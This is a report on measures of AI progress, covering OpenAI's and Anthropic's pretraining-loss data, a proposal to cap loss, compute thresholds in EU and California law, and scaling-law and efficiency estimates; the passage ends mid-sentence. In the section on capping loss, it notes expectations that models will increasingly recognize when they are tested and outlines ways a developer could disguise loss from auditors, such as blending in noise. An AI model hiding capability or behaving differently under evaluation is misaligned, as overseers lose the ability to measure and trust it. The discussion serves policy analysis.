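OpenAI's data cover 13 models, all measured on one fixed sample of its codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. All 13 are base models. OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019 and has used internal code as the test text from GPT-3.5 on, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). The levels below come from a summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), and the last two columns are calculated from them.

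| OpenAI base model | Loss | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.48 |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| The range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | 1.97–2.01 |

Loss fell unevenly between these levels. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, and that GPT-4.5 was the one clear exception in between. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and since early 2026 it has fallen about seven times faster than before. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges that it used little held-out text.

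Mowshowitz reads the flat stretch as a period in which nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from post-training. That may be right about capability, but a flat curve can also hide progress in pretraining. A developer who reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute has made a large advance, but a chart of loss against date shows it as a horizontal line. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Loss alone doesn't measure the resources used to produce a model. Two base models can both score 0.76 even if one took ten times the compute, or if one developer ran a thousand failed experiments first and the other copied the method.

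*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply by its co-founder and chief science officer Kaplan (2026), includes a chart in which the loss of Anthropic's models on the company's own codebase also falls over time. The two companies' loss levels are not comparable because they come from different texts and different tokenizers. One company's code may be more repetitive, and so easier to predict, than the other's.

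Kaplan holds that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, according to the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). But a tokenizer that splits the same text into 30% more tokens divides every per-token loss, and therefore the slope, by 1.3. Comparing percentage changes would remove this effect, but not the effect of the text's entropy, which sets a floor on the loss. A company whose test code has high entropy will see smaller percentage changes from equally good research.

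### Equal loss, unequal capability

The Anthropic post also sets the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, known as AECI. This index is separate from Epoch AI's ECI. The figures, as oaoage gives them, are approximate for loss:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
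| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3's base model does, yet scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning at run time also contributes, but it doesn't improve loss, which is measured from the probability the model gives each next token in a fixed text. OpenAI found that having a model write out a chain of thought does not lower its loss.

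Testing the post-trained model instead would not solve the problem. Post-training teaches a model to produce useful answers, which are a narrow selection of what people write, so a model can get better at this while getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

Loss is still a reasonable measure of pretraining. GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining than GPT-4o, has a lower loss and scores ten points higher. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Lorica notes that it has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. But a forecast of general strength does not show which abilities the model will have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

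How much of recent progress, then, does loss miss? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The study covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model, corrected it for the tokenizer, and fitted a linear equation:

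ECI = a − b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

The coefficient c is the yearly gain in ECI among models with equally good base models. Its estimated value is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the equation explained 90% of the variation in scores. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year over the whole reasoning era, so scores at a fixed loss rose an estimated 52% as fast as the frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

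Ivanov also tested the worry about code, using nine sets of text written after the models' training data ended and grouped into web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The result hardly differed between groups, which is some evidence that OpenAI's choice of code is not seriously misleading, at least for comparing models of this kind.

The 52% estimate is less certain than its narrow description suggests. It rests on only 19 models, which are not independent because several come from the same companies. Using only one company's models could change the estimate considerably, though 52% stayed within the error bars of every variant Ivanov tried. Ivanov could not include the largest candidate, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on the available machine. The numerator is an average over all 19 models, while the denominator is based only on the leading ones. The coefficient c includes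 the effects of everything that improved over time without affecting loss, such as longer reasoning at run time and training aimed at the benchmarks, so it does not isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning. Ivanov does not know whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

### The proposal to cap loss

Pachocki claims that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through better compression. He expects more of them as models enter the range of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. He also expects that by then current methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will recognize more often that they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross the first one until people can understand and monitor AI behavior to some concrete standard. His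 example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written chain of thought.

One clear advantage of capping loss instead of training compute is that loss falls when better methods let a developer train a stronger model with the same FLOP. Pachocki adds that the measure works the same way no matter how much of the research is done by AI systems.

Developers usually try to lower loss, but under a cap they would also benefit from making it look higher. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some tokens that do occur, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this at once, but other methods are harder to detect. For example, a developer could blend a model's predictions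 with 10% uniform noise. The probability of almost every correct token would then fall by a tenth, which would add about 0.105 to the loss, raising 0.76 to roughly 0.865. The model would still rank the same token first every time, and the developer could remove the noise at any time.

Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think that auditors could handle much of this by reading the training code, inspecting the data and briefly training the model further to bring out hidden ability. They are less sure about changes that have an innocent explanation, such as a new tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token. Davidmanheim considers the loss of a base model harder to game than most alternatives, though easy to sabotage. That seems fair. The measure is reliable when developers want it to be accurate, but a binding limit would need outside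 inspection.

Reinforcement learning poses a more serious difficulty because a developer at the cap could move its compute from pretraining to post-training and keep improving its models without breaking the rules. Anthropic warns in a post, reported by The Rupture Brief, that this "may be a more dangerous path." Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then develop still more capable systems under the cap. If Ivanov's rough estimate holds for closed models, stopping all improvement in loss would at most halve the pace of progress, even if developers did not respond by investing more in post-training.

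Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes the proposal incomplete rather than harmful, because companies could agree on a first limit and later add limits on post-training. This reply depends on the first agreement not replacing a better one. They acknowledge that risk but consider it smaller than the benefit.

The third objection is that research could continue while training is capped. Companies could keep discovering more efficient training methods without using them on their largest models. If the cap were later lifted or broken, a company could apply several years' worth of improvements at once, and a rival that stole the methods could do so without waiting. Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every way of slowing AI development creates some potential for a later jump. For example, a company could move compute back to research after a rule had diverted it, or release finished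 models whose deployment a rule had delayed. They argue that a delay is still worth having unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the time gained, but they would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, draws the opposite conclusion and would cap compute instead of the capability of trained models.

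Choosing a number is hard because the floor is unknown and loss is only weakly linked to specific dangers. Pachocki himself lists both among the proposal's difficulties. Nobody can say that 0.70 is the right place to stop without knowing what a model at 0.70 can do. This does not trouble Larsen and colleagues, because they think development should slow down now, whatever the current level. Both difficulties remain for anyone who does not share that view, and Stein-Perlman adds that no known method would give strong evidence that it was safe to resume.

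The differences between the companies' tests are easier to fix. A third party could assemble a shared private text and report every model's loss on it in bits per byte. Pachocki does not name anyone to do this. Kaplan raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

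## Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is easier to write into law than loss because developers choose how much to use before training begins, while a model's loss is unknown until it has been trained. Legislators in the EU and California have written compute into law. Compute also has a regular relationship with loss, known as a scaling law, which lets developers forecast the result of a training run from the compute they plan to use. But outsiders can only guess how much compute many leading models used, and the same amount produces better models as methods improve.

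### Estimating compute from outside

Outsiders can estimate training compute with the formula 6 × N × D from the first section if the developer publishes the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). If it publishes only hardware details, they multiply the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization.

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of OpenAI's 2020 image model iGPT-L from its training time, which was equivalent to roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. The V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 30% utilization the run comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI reported the chip-days, but Epoch AI assumed the utilization and the number format, which determines the peak speed. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations from the model's design whenever it can.

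It sorts its estimates into three classes, each with a 90% confidence range. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore has a range of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run.

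Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours for their leading models, so there is no good estimate for GPT-5, Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. For example, training a model on 200,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilization would use 6 × 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.2 × 10^27 with 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip handles twice as fast. The chip count and duration are usually guesses too. For GPT-6 Astra, Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, repeats a *New York Times* figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. This figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

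### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, trained many small language models and found that loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute grew. Ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 11%. They also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3 followed this pattern, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

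Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60% for Gopher.

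They also fitted an equation for the loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 estimates the floor set by the entropy of the text. The term with N is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from having finite data. For the example model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the equation gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.084 ≈ 1.86

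This figure is in natural-logarithm units per token on DeepMind's own mixture of text, so it cannot be compared with the 0.76 that OpenAI reports on its code.

Now give the example model ten times the compute and split the increase evenly, so that parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of 3.16. The term with N shrinks by 32% and the term with D by 28%. Further tenfold increases do the same:

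| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 1.857 | |
| 6.3 × 10^25 | 221 billion | 47 trillion | 1.807 | 0.050 |
| 6.3 × 10^26 | 700 billion | 150 trillion | 1.772 | 0.035 |
| 6.3 × 10^27 | 2.2 trillion | 474 trillion | 1.748 | 0.024 |

Each step removes about 30% of the remaining excess loss, so the reductions shrink while the cost of a run grows. At the rental prices used earlier, the run in the first row costs $9 million to $18 million and the run in the last row costs $9 billion to $18 billion. A smaller drop in loss does not necessarily mean a smaller gain in capability, because nobody knows how much capability a given drop adds at each level of loss.

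The number of tokens in the last row may also exceed the world's stock of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens for that stock. A developer who runs out of text can repeat data, generate synthetic text or put the extra compute into a larger model, but the equation was not fitted to any of these cases.

### What later work corrected

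The equation's constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and fitted the equation again. The published constants did not fit those points well, and they contradicted the paper's own advice. For the example model's budget they recommend around 100 tokens per parameter, not 20. The DeepMind team traced the problem to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. The new fit is

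L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

It recommends about 17 tokens per parameter at the same budget, in line with the original advice. It also raises the example model's predicted loss from 1.86 to 1.93, mostly because the loss floor is higher.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's 2020 result and then corrected, one at a time, the problems that made it differ from Hoffmann's. Kaplan's team had left the network's last layer out of its compute count, had raised the learning rate too slowly for small models and had not tuned other training settings to each model's size. With these fixed, the result agreed closely with Hoffmann's.

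Developers now deliberately ignore the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The example model was trained on 214 tokens per parameter. By the corrected equation, the same training compute would give the lowest loss with about 246 billion parameters and 4.3 trillion tokens, but that loss would be only 0.01 lower. The smaller example model needs less than a third as much compute for each token it processes or generates, so a company that expects heavy use will accept the slightly higher loss.

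Mixture-of-experts models need new scaling law fits because only some of their parameters are active. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public test now under way, an open training run with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Before pretraining was due to finish on December 1, the team published the score it expected on Paloma, a standard test of text prediction. Predicting a result in advance tests a scaling law much more strictly than fitting a curve to finished runs.

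### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% range is fourfold to sixfold a year. The trend covers the models in the top five by training compute, whose compute has grown about 10,000-fold. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives compute growth of 5.2-fold a year, which is consistent with the estimate of fivefold growth.

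Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) uses a similar multiplication but reaches a lower figure for growth in training compute, about 3.5-fold a year. It multiplies 2.6-fold annual growth in spending by 1.35-fold annual growth in performance per dollar. Longer training runs may explain part of the gap between the estimates. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and including it would raise the 3.5-fold figure to about 4.9-fold.

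It is hard to tell whether the fivefold rate held in 2026. An average since 2020 can hide a slowdown in the latest year, and in July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, then a year old. The figure for GPT-6 Astra suggests slower growth at OpenAI. Growth from about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 works out to about 3.8 times a year. Fivefold growth would have led to roughly 5 × 10^27. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation. GPT-6 Astra appears to have used only about 50 times as much as GPT-4, two generations earlier. Still, Epoch AI appears to have been right when it predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

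The choice of which models count as the frontier also matters. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew much faster, but those runs did not reliably produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

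In early 2025 Caputo took reports of disappointing large runs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits. OpenAI's loss data now count against that view. Cotra and Denain fit a decline in loss of about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and 0.156 a year after it. Smooth growth in compute under a fixed scaling law would have produced gradually smaller drops. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research and then launched several larger runs within five or six months, using chips it previously couldn't exploit. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. If it is correct, part of the recent fall in loss is catch-up and will not continue at the same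 speed.

Limits on the length of training runs and on chip production should slow the growth of training compute over the next few years. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can use better chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that length around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about six times in 2023. A company can increase its compute faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

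Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, though this includes the compute used to serve customers. Once the leading companies hold most of the chips, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend on total chip production. Speeding up production enough to maintain that growth would take dramatic economic changes, because the industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. Anyone who extends the fivefold trend to 2030 therefore needs a reason to expect chip output to accelerate.

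### What reinforcement learning adds to the total

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Models trained with 10^25 FLOP were therefore fairly similar, since each had mainly learned to predict a large amount of text. This is less true now that reinforcement learning uses a larger share of training compute.

Reinforcement learning also needs a different calculation. In pretraining the text already exists, so each token takes only the 6 FLOP per parameter used for training. In reinforcement learning the model must first generate its attempts, which takes another 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. If the example model makes 16 attempts at each of a million tasks and generates 10,000 tokens per attempt, the run uses 160 billion tokens at 8 FLOP per parameter, or about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1.4% of the model's pretraining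 compute. Discarded attempts and models that grade the answers change the figure. Chips usually run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training, so an outsider who applies the normal 30–50% utilization to the whole run will overestimate the total.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training cannot keep growing that fast for long. At tenfold every four months, reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match a fixed pretraining budget in eight months. At that point, tripling reinforcement learning compute would require about as much additional compute as tripling the pretraining run.

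Early gains from reinforcement learning were very large. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a base model trained further by reinforcement learning alone, went from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, with a fifth as much compute as its pretraining had used. The Chinchilla equation cannot predict such a gain, because it describes only the loss of the base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments to look for an equivalent law. Success rates followed an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, and some training methods had higher ceilings than others, so a developer with an inferior method can reach a limit that more compute will not raise.

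### Equal compute, unequal models

Training compute is an input, and models trained with the same amount of it can differ in capability. In 2022, Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher with about the same training FLOP by using a different split between parameters and data. Better network designs and cleaner data also improve performance for a given amount of compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

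Recent differences between developers are larger still. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, for around $0.5 million. With ten times more compute, it then clearly outperformed every publicly available open base model on text prediction tests. These results cover only pretraining, and a base model still needs post-training to compete as an assistant or agent.

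Two models with identical pretraining can differ in capability because of post-training, as GPT-4o and o1 probably do. Distillation can also create a difference, since the student's FLOP count leaves out the teacher's. Software around the finished model adds capability without any training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's general model much better at programming by giving it access to tools and files.

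More compute reliably lowers loss when the method is held fixed, and the developers with the best methods also tend to have the most chips. Compute is most informative about capability in comparisons within one model family, and least informative in comparisons between an old model and a new one or between a copied model and an original.

### Thresholds in law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model's risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model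 and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI had used the same 10^26 figure, but President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

The largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. DeepSeek-V3 is below both, although it scores higher than the Llama model on the ECI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% less than the European threshold, so whether it crosses that threshold may depend on how regulators count the training of its specialist copies and the generation of its synthetic data.

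The main argument for these thresholds is practical. Epoch AI points out that a company decides roughly how much compute to use before training, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that the number is comparable across companies. Caputo adds that large runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and that a high threshold spares small companies and ordinary users. On this view, the threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, without measuring how dangerous they are, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the companies that spend the most.

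Critics reply that the models a compute threshold captures are becoming less representative of those that matter. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, performance that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later. Magic's first model used roughly one-fiftieth of the European threshold, and its larger one used about a fifth. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed threshold. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates at over 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projects from current trends that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

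Both laws provide for revising the threshold. The Commission can amend the European one, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as methods improve, to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in the example above. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise with their training compute, and would reach 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP after three years of fivefold annual growth. These two thresholds differ by a factor of about 3,000. A falling threshold would eventually cover many small developers, which would remove one of the main reasons for using compute as the measure.

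Epoch AI doubts that revision would be enough in either case. Regulators could adjust if only pretraining methods were improving, but nobody yet knows how to weigh a FLOP of reinforcement learning or distillation against a FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI suggests combining compute with tests of capability, or regulating companies and applications instead of individual models. The Commission can partly do this through its power to designate models based on what they can do. Caputo doubts that this power will be enough, since officials with limited staff must first decide which models to examine, and compute is their only clear cutoff. Caputo would have developers disclose more and have regulators also monitor data, run-time compute and new methods. SB 53's revenue test is a partial step toward regulating companies, but it applies only to developers that have crossed 10^26 FLOP. A company that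 built a highly capable model with a fiftieth of that amount would fall outside the law, whatever its revenue.

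## Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A company that matches a rival's model with a fiftieth of the training compute has better methods, such as a better network design, training settings or data. A method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less training compute to reach a fixed level of performance. Forecasters often multiply growth in efficiency by growth in training compute to get growth in a single quantity, effective compute. Estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things.

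### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with C FLOP, the new method reaches it with

C / f(C)

The gain in algorithmic efficiency from a new training method is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the new one needs, both measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If the old method needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the new one 2 × 10^24, the gain is 3. Performance can mean loss on a fixed text or a score on a test, and the same method can have a different gain on each.

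Effective compute is then

effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain since a reference date

Effective compute is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of the reference date. The example model from the earlier sections used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If its training methods are three times as efficient as those of a year before, its effective compute is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with the previous year as the reference date.

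Growth rates multiply in the same way. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a little below Epoch AI's current estimate, and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year, or about 182-fold in two years.

Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency is valid only if the two do not overlap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes one way to count the same improvement twice. A company buys more chips, and utilization falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then restore utilization to 60%. They may regard this as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but a forecaster who assumes constant utilization has already included it in the growth of compute. Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflates a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency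 improves about fourfold a year.

### Estimates from published models

The best-known estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is that the required compute halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard texts, Wikitext and Penn Treebank, and fitted a scaling law in which efficiency improves exponentially with time. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues put the cumulative gain at about 22,000-fold.

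The regression assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the study's first author, acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting bias could be large, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The study also covers only text prediction. The researchers told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that they had not measured progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

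Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score fitted to results on many benchmarks, the approach behind the ECI. They related the score to training compute by

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute adds, and b reflects the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models. Within a family, Meta used the same methods at four sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among non-distilled models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain as much capability from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

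e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models, with a k of 0.20, give an estimate of fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models, with a k of 0.12, give 20-fold. If compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the observed improvement. Across the three families the estimates range from 1-fold, meaning no gain, to 50-fold.

The same research team also compared models directly, measuring how much less compute later models needed to reach a given capability score. Their central estimate was a tenfold reduction per year, with a range from 2-fold to 400-fold. Direct comparison is simple but unreliable over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold saving every month for a year would give a 5^12-fold reduction, or about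 244 million-fold. The two companies had methods of different quality at the same time, so this calculation is almost useless for measuring progress over time.

Measuring efficiency gains over a longer interval gives a more plausible figure. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU. From this, Epoch AI calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

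### Controlled experiments

Published models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which innovations mattered. Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations separately by ablation, which means removing one component or replacing it with an older version. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss.

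Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the network's internal values before each layer instead of after it. Improving the optimizer, the rule for updating the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a better way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The full modern design was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modeling before the transformer, whereas multiplying the separate estimates gives 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare replacing one part at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T. Such replacements therefore exaggerate how much each part has improved. Even with generous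 allowances for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers, the total gain was only about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold figure from published models.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides similar evidence. Participants compete to train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text in the least time on eight H100 chips. A baseline from early 2024 took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year.

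Better software can reduce training time without reducing FLOP, by making the chips work faster. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that nearly all the savings came from using fewer FLOP, while faster execution contributed only about 1.1-fold. Gundlach puts the total efficiency gain at about 30-fold and treats the baseline as 2019 technology, which gives 1.6-fold a year through 2026.

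Participants began by adding techniques that researchers had already published, so it would be misleading to spread the same gain over the two years of the contest, which would give about 5.5-fold a year. But the choice of start date is a judgment, and Gundlach gives no error range. The error appears considerable, since for 2019 to 2023 the speedrun rate implies a total gain of 6.8-fold, while the ablation study implies 2.85-fold.

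The contest holds the data and network size fixed, so it misses gains from changing either. Including a roughly tenfold gain from better data and better use of it would raise Gundlach's estimate to 2.2-fold a year. But the contest may also overstate progress, because participants have tuned their methods to this one task, and its founder, Keller Jordan, thinks some of their tricks will not work on larger networks.

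Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also varied the data. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave a 1.57-fold gain per year (error range 1.49 to 1.65). This compounds to about 15-fold over six years, a third of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

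This supports Beren Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on recipes mattered little, since much of it made very large training runs possible. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text without losing the benefit of good text.

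Training costs in dollars fall faster than FLOP requirements because chips also get cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who matched GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5 and better use of the hardware 2.5. By this estimate, the cost would have fallen about 1.9-fold a year without cheaper hardware.

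### Gains that grow with scale

The 76-fold and 22,000-fold estimates are easier to reconcile if the gain depends on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitting a curve to each. The excess loss, the part above the floor set by the text, fell with compute C as follows:

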